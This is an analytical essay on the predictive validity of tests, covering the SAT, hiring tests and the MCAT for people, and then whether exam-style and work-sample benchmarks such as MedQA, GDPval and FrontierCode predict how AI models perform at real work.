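The two sides disagree mainly because they controlled for different things. According to The Journalist's Resource's *The role of socioeconomic status in SAT score, grades and college-admissions decisions*, Sackett's team measured socioeconomic status by combining each parent's education with the parents' income. Rothstein controlled for the student's race and the makeup of the whole high school. A school's makeup also reflects its teachers, courses and other students, and in Zwick's data much of the link between income and SAT scores comes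 from differences between schools.

Rothstein has since collected coefficients from four studies, with and without controls for social background. Units differ between rows, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

| Students and outcome | SAT | High school grades |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, 1990s, first-year grades | 0.906 → 0.725 (−20%) | 0.583 → 0.604 (+4%) |
| University of California, 2015, first-year grades | 0.38 → 0.34 (−11%) | 0.22 → 0.34 (+55%) |
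| Ivy-Plus, grades throughout college | 0.166 → 0.099 (−41%) | 0.105 → 0.154 (+46%) |
| Ivy-Plus, job at a prestigious firm | 0.207 → 0.131 (−37%) | 0.037 → 0.156 (more than fourfold) |

Rothstein emphasizes how far the SAT's coefficient falls relative to that of high school grades. In the 2015 data, this relative drop was 42%, but the SAT's own coefficient fell only 11%. Most of the relative drop came from high school grades becoming more predictive, probably because grading standards differ between high schools.

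The drops of about 40% in the SAT's coefficient at Ivy-Plus colleges are harder to reconcile with Sackett's results. The controls in those estimates include race and gender as well as family income and high school, so they remove more than controlling for socioeconomic status alone would.

The two sides also ask different questions. Sackett's team asks whether the SAT is only a proxy for family status, and their data show that it isn't. Rothstein asks how much credit the test deserves if an admissions office refuses to reward applicants for being rich. He points out that the value of the parents' car, or knowing the rules of lacrosse, would probably predict college grades too, and nobody thinks colleges should select on those.

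The comparison with lacrosse fits only the part of the SAT's predictive power that disappears after controlling for social background, since knowing lacrosse doesn't help anyone solve equations. But some of that part may be real preparation from better schools, which matters in a calculus class wherever students got it. A college that wants to predict grades can use the whole correlation, but one that wants to reward what students achieved with the opportunities they had should discount the part that comes from their schools.

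### Does the test work equally well within each group?

A test can also rank people more accurately within one group than within another, which psychologists call *differential validity*. This is separate from calibration, since a test could correlate 0.49 with grades among both Black and White students even if Black students' grades averaged 0.1 points below White students' at every score.

Dahlke, Sackett and Kuncel, in *Effects of Range Restriction and Criterion Contamination on Differential Validity*, examined this in 363,004 students who entered 107 American colleges between 2006 and 2009. The raw correlations were lower for Black, Hispanic and Asian students than for White students, and lower for men than for women. The researchers then made two corrections.

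One correction was for range restriction, which can differ between groups. A college that picks mostly high scorers admits a narrower range of scores from a group with a lower average, which reduces that group's correlation more. The other correction was for course choice. Like Berry and Sackett, they worked course by course, using only courses with students from every group, and then calculated what the correlation would be if everyone had taken the same full set of courses.

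| Group | First-year grades, raw | First-year grades, corrected | Four-year grades, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Black | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Hispanic | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Asian | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Men | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Women | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

For first-year grades, the corrections removed nearly all of the difference between White students and Black or Hispanic students. Over four years, a statistically significant gap of 0.05 between Black and White students remained. The SAT was a weaker predictor for Asian students throughout. The gap between men and women grew after the corrections, and Dahlke and colleagues don't know why.

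These differences are modest in practice. Using the first-year figures, a man in the top half of male scorers has a 67% chance of being in the top half of men's grades, and a woman in the top half of female scorers has a 70% chance of being in the top half of women's. The results for race are less settled than the sample size would lead readers to expect. A smaller 2013 study with older data made the same corrections and found that they *widened* the racial differences. The College Board funded the newer study and supplied its data.

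### Validity and racial gaps in hiring

Score gaps affect employers more directly than colleges, because many employers use cut-off scores. In the 2022 revision of the hiring estimates, the average gap between White and Black applicants ranged from about 0.2 standard deviations for structured interviews to about 0.8 for cognitive ability tests. The last column below is calculated from the gap, assuming that scores are normally distributed and that half of White applicants pass the cut-off.

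| Method | Validity | Black–White gap | Black applicants who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.42 | 0.2 | 42% |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.40 | 0.5 | 31% |
| Biodata scored from past data | 0.38 | 0.3 | 38% |
| Work samples | 0.33 | 0.7 | 24% |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.31 | 0.8 | 21% |

Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a hiring method raises concern if one group's pass rate is below four fifths of another's. Here the threshold is 40%, and only structured interviews meet it. They would also fall short with a stricter cut-off. If 10% of White applicants passed, about 7% of Black applicants would, which is below the 8% threshold.

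Under the 1998 estimates, an employer who avoided ability tests because of the gap gave up one of the best predictors available. Under the revised estimates, the method with the highest validity also has the smallest gap in the table. An employer who adds an ability test to an interview still faces a trade-off. If the two correlate 0.20, the best weighted combination has a validity of 0.48 instead of 0.42, and a gap of about 0.55 standard deviations instead of 0.2. If half of White applicants pass, the share of Black applicants who pass falls from 42% to 29%. The average hire performs about 0.05 standard deviations better, which for skilled workers is worth roughly 1.5% of output.

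This problem remains even when a test is perfectly calibrated. If a calibrated ability test has a validity of 0.31 and Black applicants score 0.8 standard deviations lower on average than White applicants, the gap in job performance is only 0.31 × 0.8, or 0.25 standard deviations. About 40% of Black applicants would perform better on the job than the average White applicant, but only 21% would score higher on the test. The lower a test's validity, the more its score gap overstates the gap in performance. An employer can therefore treat everyone with the same score alike and still turn away capable Black applicants at a higher rate than capable White ones.

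### The MCAT

*Do Racial and Ethnic Group Differences in Performance on the MCAT Exam Reflect Test Bias?* (Davis et al., 2013) reported that Black and Latino examinees had lower average scores than White examinees. The gaps were similar to those on other admission tests and in applicants' college grades. Parents' income and education also differed between the groups, which may explain part of the gap in scores.

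Davis and colleagues found no evidence that the MCAT was biased against Black and Latino applicants, judging by how they later did in medical school. Because they didn't look at patient care, they couldn't rule out a bias that the exam shares with medical school assessments. The study was part of a review of the MCAT for the AAMC, which owns the exam, and it covers the version in use before 2015.

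Medical schools accepted applicants from the different groups at similar rates despite the gaps in their MCAT scores. A strict cut-off would not have produced that result, so admissions committees must have given substantial weight to other things.

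## The argument that exam scores say little about AI at work

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a new model for its chatbot ChatGPT, along with the model's results on exams written for people. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives its SAT scores as 710 in reading and writing and 700 in math. On a simulated bar exam, the test that lawyers in most American states must pass to practice, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI put in the top 10% of test takers. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, in the bottom 10%. The report also describes GPT-4 as less capable than people in many real-world situations, but the bar exam result got most of the attention.

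The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They suspected that GPT-4 had seen some of the questions in training. They thought OpenAI had chosen the wrong measure even if it hadn't, because models solve problems differently from people and lawyers don't answer bar exam questions at work. They wanted studies of professionals using AI tools in their own work.

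### The bar exam percentile

OpenAI gave no source for its claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of bar exam takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the figure matched a chart of scores from the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time takers. Martínez also estimated where GPT-4 would rank in other groups of test-takers.

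| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score of 298 has held up better than its percentile. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice section, GPT-4 got 75.6% right, compared with 75.7% originally. He had more doubts about the essays, because the original graders had no official rubric and at first knew that they were grading a model. Even so, GPT-4 passed comfortably. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gives the score as 297, compared with Arizona's high pass mark of 273.

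Martínez corrected the comparison between GPT-4's score and people's scores. He doubts that the bar exam is a good proxy for competence as a lawyer, in people or in models, but he didn't test whether the score predicts legal work. In Alexander (2024), *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, he adds that people have little reason to score far above the pass mark, so the exam understates what many lawyers could do. He also considers the essays, where GPT-4 did worst, closer to lawyers' daily work than the rest of the exam.

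### Interviewing a model

In 2025 Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, turned the criticism into advice for companies, writing, "You wouldn't hire a VP based solely on their SAT scores." In *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, published in One Useful Thing, he points out that a popular benchmark asks for the average skull capacity of *Homo erectus* and that nobody knows what a right answer shows about a model.

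Mollick wants companies to build realistic tasks from their own work, run each model on them several times, and have experts grade the results. He also suggests testing a model's judgment. He asked several models, ten times each, to rate a dubious business idea, delivering guacamole by drone, from 1 to 10. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but some models rated the idea much higher than others. A company that takes advice from one model thousands of times would keep getting the same slant.

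Hiring researchers would call most of this a work sample rather than an interview. Mollick also describes a looser method, "vibes", which is closer to an unstructured interview. People give every new model a favorite odd request, such as a picture of an otter on a plane. Nobody has shown that structure helps as much with models as it does with people, but a company that follows Mollick's advice should probably write its tasks and scoring guide before it looks at any answers.

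The line about the vice president is less convincing than it sounds. Companies ignore a candidate's SAT score mainly because they have better evidence, such as twenty years of work history, and the score would add little to it. A model released last week has no work history, so until a company runs its own tests, benchmark scores may be most of the evidence it has.

### Two forms of the argument

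People who say that exam scores reveal little about AI at work usually have one of two arguments in mind. One starts from the weakness of tests in general:

1. Exams and similar tests predict people's performance at work only weakly.
2. A benchmark made of exam questions is the same kind of test, given to a model.
3. A test that predicts weakly for people also predicts weakly for models.
4. So a model's exam score says little about how well it will work.

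The other starts from the success of exams with people:

1. Exams predict people's performance well, because people who pass usually also have skills that the exam doesn't test.
2. The job depends on those other skills.
3. A model can pass the exam without having them.
4. So a model's exam score says much less about its work than the same score would say about a person's.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter make the second argument in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026). They say the bar exam works for people because the understanding needed to pass carries over to the job, whereas a model's score measures only its performance on the exam. Narayanan and Kapoor make both arguments. They say that professional exams put too much weight on knowledge and too little on practical skill, a criticism that also applies when people take them, and that exams designed for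 people aren't valid for models.

The two arguments can't both be right, because their first premises contradict each other. Judging by the evidence on people, the first premise of the weak-test argument is about half true. Ability tests correlate modestly with supervisors' ratings, but the MCAT predicts medical school grades well, and doctors' board exam scores predicted their patients' survival when supervisors' ratings didn't.

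The argument's third premise is its weakest. Correlations for people are low partly because ratings are unreliable, employers have already screened out many of the weakest candidates, and people vary in motivation. The correlation for AI models could be lower or higher, because different problems would affect it.

Evidence that exam scores predict how well people do their jobs supports the missing-skills argument. If doctors with higher licensing scores have fewer patients die, the scores reflect some real ability that a model with the same score might lack. But studies of people cannot show whether models lack it.

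A critic can avoid the contradiction by combining the two arguments. If exams predict people's performance weakly, they give little reason to expect a model's score to predict its work. If exams predict well because people who score well also have other skills, we can't expect the same of a model's score without evidence that the model has those skills. This argument is consistent and I think it's mostly right, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that research on people can't establish what a model's score predicts. The score might still predict the model's work, and the only way to find out is to compare models' scores with their work.

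*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes the missing-skills argument precise. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to catch the mistake. Let *F* be the set of all the ways people understand or misunderstand a concept. A good exam contains a set of questions, called a keystone, that only the correct member of *F* answers perfectly, so a perfect score proves that a person understands the concept. If models can misunderstand in ways outside *F*, a model might answer every keystone question correctly without understanding the concept, so its perfect score would not prove understanding.

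The team tested this on seven models from 2024 and early 2025, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model still misjudged whether an example fit it a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. It failed 40% of the time when asked to write or edit an example. People who can define the sunk cost fallacy also miss examples of it, so some of these failures aren't unique to models.

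Later studies find that the gap between knowing and applying depends heavily on the task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognize what a character in a story believes with how well they use that to predict or judge behavior. Recognition was 21 to 72 percentage points better on one test, but the gap was at most 8.5 points on another. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus were better at judging whether an answer was acceptable than at listing all the acceptable answers. With the models' extended reasoning turned off, the gap ranged from 4 points on one kind of problem to 26 on another.

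### Medical licensing questions as a benchmark

Medicine is a good place to check the third premise, that a model can pass without the other skills. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models tested the models on benchmarks made from medical exams. The most common benchmark, MedQA, uses multiple-choice questions in the style of the USMLE, the American medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and asks, for example, for the diagnosis.

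Models now do better on these questions than doctors. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models in *From Small to Large*, and the best two scored 94.7% on MedQA, compared with 87% for human experts and a pass mark of 60%. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four leading models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national medical exam.

One reason to discount AI exam scores is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. Narayanan and Kapoor found their clearest evidence of it in programming. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, and the model regularly solved easy Codeforces problems published before September 5 of that year but none published after September 12.

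OpenAI looked for contamination by taking three random strings of 50 characters from each exam question and searching the training data for them. It found 39% of the questions on the LSAT, the law school admission test, and 19% of those on a medical self-assessment exam, but none from the bar exam. GPT-4 did no better on the medical questions found in its training data than on the others, and it did worse on the LSAT questions found there, so OpenAI concluded that contamination mattered little. Narayanan and Kapoor called the method superficial because it would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed.

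Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for memorization by showing models only the four answer choices and asking them to reconstruct the question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions. That is hard to do without having seen them, although a distinctive set of choices can give a question away. The models' accuracy was 7.4 points lower on questions they couldn't reconstruct. That suggests the scores are somewhat inflated, but most of the correct answers were to questions the models couldn't reconstruct, so memory of particular questions probably explains only a small part of the scores.

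A subtler problem is that models remember so much in general. *Performance of Large Language Models on Cognitive Aptitude Testing* notes that licensing exams mainly test stored knowledge. Martínez says that a model in effect takes an exam "open-book", because it was trained on so much text. A person who scores well on a licensing exam, or on the MCAT's knowledge sections, has also shown that they will study, but a model's recall is not evidence of diligence.

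Recall also helps more when the right answer is on the page. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer choices from the medical questions, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Doctors don't get answer choices with their patients, though people would probably lose points without them too, and some questions have no single right answer once the choices are gone. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, found a similar weakness in 21 models tested on 29 patient cases. The models were worst at listing the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms, and better at the final diagnosis and at managing the illness.

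Models can also do worse when a question is changed slightly. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct choice in 68 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer. All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 lost 9 points, OpenAI's o3-mini lost 16 and Llama 3.3 lost 38. The models trained to reason at length lost the least. People also find such options harder, and the study had no human group, but a 38-point drop is hard to explain that way. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar problem in eleven models, which often repeated a remembered solution to a familiar puzzle after a small change had made that solution wrong.

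GPT-4's bar exam score also depends on how the questions are asked. In Martínez's tests, it got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when simply asked to answer, and 79.5% when given careful instructions and worked examples. Among first-time takers, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles. A person's score has an error margin too, but a model's score depends partly on the skill of whoever wrote the instructions.

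Finally, doctors are assessed in many ways besides the licensing exam. Before taking Step 2 CK, a student has got into medical school, passed years of courses and worked on hospital wards under supervision. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) lists some of what the written exam leaves out, including taking a patient's history, examining the patient and deciding with incomplete information. A written exam for students can leave these out because medical schools teach and assess them elsewhere, but a model that takes the exam may not have been taught or assessed on them.

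Clinical work also involves linked decisions, as *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* points out, whereas benchmarks score each question separately. If a model is right 95% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it gets all five steps of a case right only 77% of the time.

Alaa and colleagues tested seven models on MedQA exam questions and on real patient cases. For each question, they found ten patients whose doctors' notes involved the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 got 71% on the exam questions and 28% on the real cases, while Llama 3 got 54% and 48%. Across the seven models, the correlation between the two scores was about −0.06.

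Seven models are far too few for this correlation to be strong support for the critics, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.7. GPT-4 also often gave no answer on the real notes, and the correlation without GPT-4 is 0.18. The result is weak evidence about whether the exam ranks models correctly, and better evidence that models did worse on messy records than on tidy exam questions.

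Even a model that did well on patient notes would not necessarily do well in a clinic. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, separates a model's benchmark answers, the output of a product built on the model, the work after a person has reviewed it, and the consequences. Each step needs its own evidence, and all the evidence has to concern the same product, users and conditions. In one of his examples, companies advertised that their legal research tools would not invent material because of how they were built, and researchers later found invented material in answers to more than 17% of queries. The chain of evidence from the MCAT to patients' survival has the same weakness.

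### Replies to the argument

The best reply to the missing-skills argument is that skills may occur together in models, as they do in people. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and a single general factor can often summarize much of this correlation. Mollick agrees that benchmarks taken together track some underlying ability, and he thinks its growth shows up in real work. If so, a model with a high exam score probably has many of the other skills, even though it didn't acquire them in medical school.

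The strength of this reply depends on which benchmarks are correlated. Scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks could rise together because both reward recall, much as MCAT scores predict scores on later exams better than they predict ratings on the ward. Release date could also be a confounder, as family background can be for the SAT. A correlation between exam scores and performance on very different tasks, among models of about the same age, would be much stronger evidence.

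Defenders of benchmarks can also accept the weak-test argument's first premise and deny that it matters much, because a benchmark with a low correlation is still useful for choosing a model. Suppose a benchmark correlates only 0.30 with performance at a company's tasks. The top scorer among ten models will, on average, be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on the benchmark, and so about 0.46 standard deviations above the mean at the company's tasks. The company gets this gain just by looking up a table.

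However, a company that picks one model for all its work can't expect its mistakes to average out, as an employer who hires a hundred people using a weak test can. With a correlation of 0.30, the standard deviation of the chosen model's performance around the prediction is still 95% of what it would be if the company had picked at random. That is a good reason to use benchmarks to draw up a shortlist and Mollick's method to choose from it.

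The third reply concerns range restriction. Leading models have similar scores, much like the people an employer has already hired, but scores vary widely when old and small models are included. Nananukul and Kejriwal's results show the effect with two sets of medical questions, MedQA and MedBullets, the second written for students preparing for licensing exams. Scores on the two sets correlate 0.94 across all 14 models. The correlation falls to 0.73 among the ten best models overall and to zero among the best four, whose scores are so close that chance decides their order.

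Both sets are exam questions, so these figures don't show that either predicts clinical work. But the correlation should be higher across a wider range of models whatever the criterion. If a benchmark correlates 0.30 with work among similar models, and scores are three times as spread out across all models, the usual correction gives a correlation of 0.69 across all models. That figure depends on the correction's assumptions holding for models. The chance that a model in the top half on the benchmark is also in the top half at the work then rises from 60% to 74%.

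This reply would explain why both sides can cite experience that supports their view. Someone comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in 2023 saw a large rise in exam scores and a clear improvement in everyday use. Someone choosing between two leading models that score a point apart on MedQA learns almost nothing from the difference. The critics' case is strongest for this second choice, which is the one most companies face.

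## Reviews of what AI benchmarks contain, and benchmarks built from real work

Before anyone has data on how a model performs in use, a company can read a benchmark's questions and judge whether they resemble its own work. A close match is evidence of content validity. Researchers have examined hundreds of AI benchmarks this way, and some companies have built new benchmarks from tasks that people do in their jobs.

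### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) began their review, *Measuring what Matters*, with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both a benchmark and language models. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small AI model, to discard papers that looked irrelevant, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

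For each paper, an expert recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored the answers, and what its creators claimed. The team coded 46 of the papers twice to see whether experts agreed. Agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, so the percentages below are approximate.

Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, even though a paper could qualify if its creators suggested that their design captured what users want better than earlier designs did. Researchers who study hiring would be more interested in a comparison with a more realistic setting, which 31.2% of the papers made.

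Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete tasks from real life, such as writing a database query to answer a user's request. Existing material such as human exams supplied questions for 38.2%, and 40.0% used at least some multiple-choice questions. For scoring, 81.3% relied at least partly on an exact match with an answer key. Exact matching works for arithmetic, but few of the documents a lawyer drafts have a single right answer.

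Reusing exam questions can also narrow a benchmark in ways its users may not notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American math contest that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's AIME score is a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers, which are harder for models.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and two models get 85% and 87% of them right. The chance error (standard error) in a score is

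√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. That gives about 1.6 points for one model and 1.5 for the other, and about 2.2 points for the difference between them. A two-point lead is therefore smaller than the typical chance error. Comparing the models question by question usually reduces the error, because both face the same questions, but a reader who sees only two percentages can't do that.

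### Which jobs the benchmarks cover

The review stops at 2024, and developers have since published many benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software instead of just answering questions. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, published in October 2026, compares 29 of them with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides American work into 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks.

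Mercor had a language model read each test item and tag it with every task it seemed to represent. A task counted as covered if at least five items were tagged with it. By this measure, the benchmarks covered 924 tasks, about 5% of the total, and 208 of the 923 occupations had at least one covered task. Using separate estimates of how long people spend on each task, Mercor calculates that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage.

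Mercor left out benchmarks made up only of questions, such as the medical exam benchmark MedQA. The 29 benchmarks on its map are among those most like real work, but they still leave out most of that work.

Some of the missing work is physical, which a test run on a computer can't contain much of, but office work has large gaps too. Of the tasks AI might help with, the benchmarks covered many done by lawyers but hardly any done by legal secretaries or court clerks. They reached 29 of 36 occupations in computing and math, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education. Mercor found that, among tasks equally suited to AI, the benchmarks were more likely to cover those in occupations with a larger total wage bill.

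Several of Mercor's choices lower its coverage figures. It included only benchmarks that leading models had not yet mastered, which removes tests of the tasks they do best. It also limited the number of benchmarks per job family, which understates coverage of software engineering. Mercor calls its results provisional and says any incomplete list of benchmarks will make coverage look too low.

*Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports much higher figures. Researchers sorted more than 10,000 examples from 43 agent benchmarks and found that OpenAI's GDPval alone covered 47.8% of work activities, while all 43 together covered 56.5%. Their list had 5,806 computer-based activities, so it left out most physical work, and Mercor's rule of five items per task is also demanding. Even so, the project page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, criticizes agent benchmarks for focusing on programming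 when 92.4% of employment is in other fields.

The O\*NET database is incomplete. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* describes a Stanford working paper from October 2026 that collected workers' own accounts of their days and found 79 unlisted tasks across six occupations. A benchmark could cover every listed task for a job and still miss part of what people in that job do.

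Mercor has a commercial interest in these gaps. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), written by its chief executive, says the company gives businesses the data and evaluation they need to build their own models. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that the new money will help it sell evaluation of AI agents to large companies. The finding that benchmarks barely cover 90% of working hours helps advertise these services. Mercor also checked its language model's tags against human experts only on its own benchmarks. But it publishes its list and its method, so other researchers can redo the count.

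### GDPval

Hiring researchers would call GDPval a work sample because OpenAI built it from tasks that professionals had done in their own jobs. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer, 44 in all.

OpenAI then recruited people from those occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, and screened them with a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each expert wrote a request like one they might get at work, attached the files needed to do it, and supplied a finished piece of work such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. The average task would take an expert about seven hours. Other experts reviewed each of the 1,320 tasks about five times, and OpenAI published 220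 of them.

Experts also do the scoring. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a specialist sees the task and two unlabeled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a person, and ranks them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model did each of the 220 public tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The best model in the 2025 paper was Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the human expert's 47.6% of the time.

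Two graders looking at the same pair agreed 71% of the time. If models and people win about equally often and graders rarely call a tie, the arcsine formula for top-half chances converts 71% agreement to a correlation of about 0.61 between two graders' judgments. That is close to the 0.52 to 0.60 that hiring researchers assume for two supervisors rating the same employee. GDPval averages nine judgments per task, so its overall scores are less noisy than a single comparison.

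The blinding was imperfect, because graders could often have guessed which work came from a model. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Presentation also affected the grades. Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. A general instruction to carefully check its work removed the squares and, together with other small changes, raised its win rate by about 5 points. The score therefore depends partly on how the prompt is written, as GPT-4's bar exam score did.

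Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval leaves out parts of real work. A model gets one attempt at a fully described task, with every relevant file attached, and can't ask the client to clarify. The tasks also exclude proprietary software, conversations with colleagues and knowledge that people gain only by working somewhere. Models performed worse when the team gave them less of the kind of context that new employees spend much of their first month gathering.

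Scores have risen greatly since then. In 2026 Mercor published scores on the original public tasks alongside scores on an extended version with new tasks that it withholds from developers.

| Model | Original public tasks | Mercor's extended version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | −13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | −22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | −24.2 |
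| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | −25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | −27.4 |

Harder tasks would lower every score, but they don't easily explain why one model lost 13 points and another 27, or why the model with the lowest public score came first. Some developers may have trained their models on the public tasks or similar material. However, these five models are the leaders on the extended version, and picking models by one score makes the two scores look less related, as in the Google example. Mercor also benefits if customers distrust public tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has since taken first place in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

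### Agents' Last Exam

Each GDPval task is one well-described job that ends in a document or file. Agents' Last Exam (2026) has longer workflows in specialized fields, and the agent can use a computer in any way a person could, by clicking, typing or writing scripts. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, more than 300 industry experts have contributed over 1,500 tasks in 55 fields, with a target of 5,000 tasks. In one of its examples, the agent turns a flat blueprint into a 3D model, simulates where a plastic phone shell might fail under heat, and generates the cutting paths to machine it.

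The benchmark scores the result, not the method. This is more objective than GDPval's expert comparisons, but it favors work whose success can be verified. Someone can check whether a mold simulation runs properly, but a consultant's advice might take years to prove right or wrong.

In the fall of 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rate on the 147 public tasks, at 38.2%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 34.2% and GPT-6 Sol at 32.2%. Claude's average score was much higher, at 63.2%, presumably because the score gives partial credit. The pass rate is more relevant to a company that needs finished work, but the average score might be more useful to one with staff who can complete partly finished work.

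With 147 tasks, the chance error on a pass rate of 38.2% is about 4 points, so the four-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is too small to show which model is better. Progress over time is clearer, since the leader in Snorkel AI's earlier standings, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5, scored roughly 26% overall.

A buyer can also compare costs on the leaderboard. Running Claude Opus 5.5 through the tasks cost an estimated $1,340, compared with $318 for GPT-6 Sol, whose pass rate was only 6 points lower. Employers consider wages as well as test scores when they hire, but few benchmarks report both scores and costs.

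### FrontierCode 2.0

Programming has more work-like benchmarks than any other field. Many of them, including SWE-bench, count a code change as correct if it passes automated tests. But maintainers, the people who look after a software project, often reject code that passes its tests because it ignores the project's conventions or will be hard to change later. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore built a benchmark to measure whether a maintainer would accept the change. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin.

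Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) extends the method. More than 20 maintainers of open-source software wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and also wrote the grading criteria. A solution that misses any blocking criterion gets zero, and the other criteria determine how much credit an acceptable solution earns.

The instructions are deliberately incomplete. A prompt might report a bug in one part of the code when a similar part has the same bug, and a thorough engineer would fix both. This addresses the weakness that Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledged in GDPval. Cognition compares these instructions with a Terminal-Bench 4.0 prompt that specifies exactly what to build and even how much faster it has to run.

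When Cognition launched version 2.0 on October 27, 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the highest score in its comparison. A model's score can be lower than its share of acceptable solutions but not higher, because an unacceptable solution gets zero and an acceptable one gets at most full marks.

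The new version also separates models better. Eight models scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1 and between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0. A wider spread makes a benchmark more useful for choosing between models, as long as the extra difficulty reflects something that matters in the work.

FrontierCode scores may not show whether a maintainer would merge the code. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the real project adopted. Cognition says its reviewers often found subtle flaws in the real changes, and in one case an agent found a security hole. If so, FrontierCode applies a stricter standard than maintainers usually do. It measures whether code meets criteria that a maintainer wrote in advance, but a busy maintainer might merge code that fails those criteria, or reject code for reasons no one wrote down.

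### Getting it right every time

Work-like benchmarks usually report a model's average success rate, but people rarely need a job done just once. Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), released in November 2026, tests whether models succeed consistently at simple tasks. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

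The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When allowed four tries within a family, they got at least one right in every family. When all four had to be right, the five models averaged 85.8%, from a low of 80.5% to a high of 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Kelly and colleagues call this a model's reliability, which differs from the reliability of a test.

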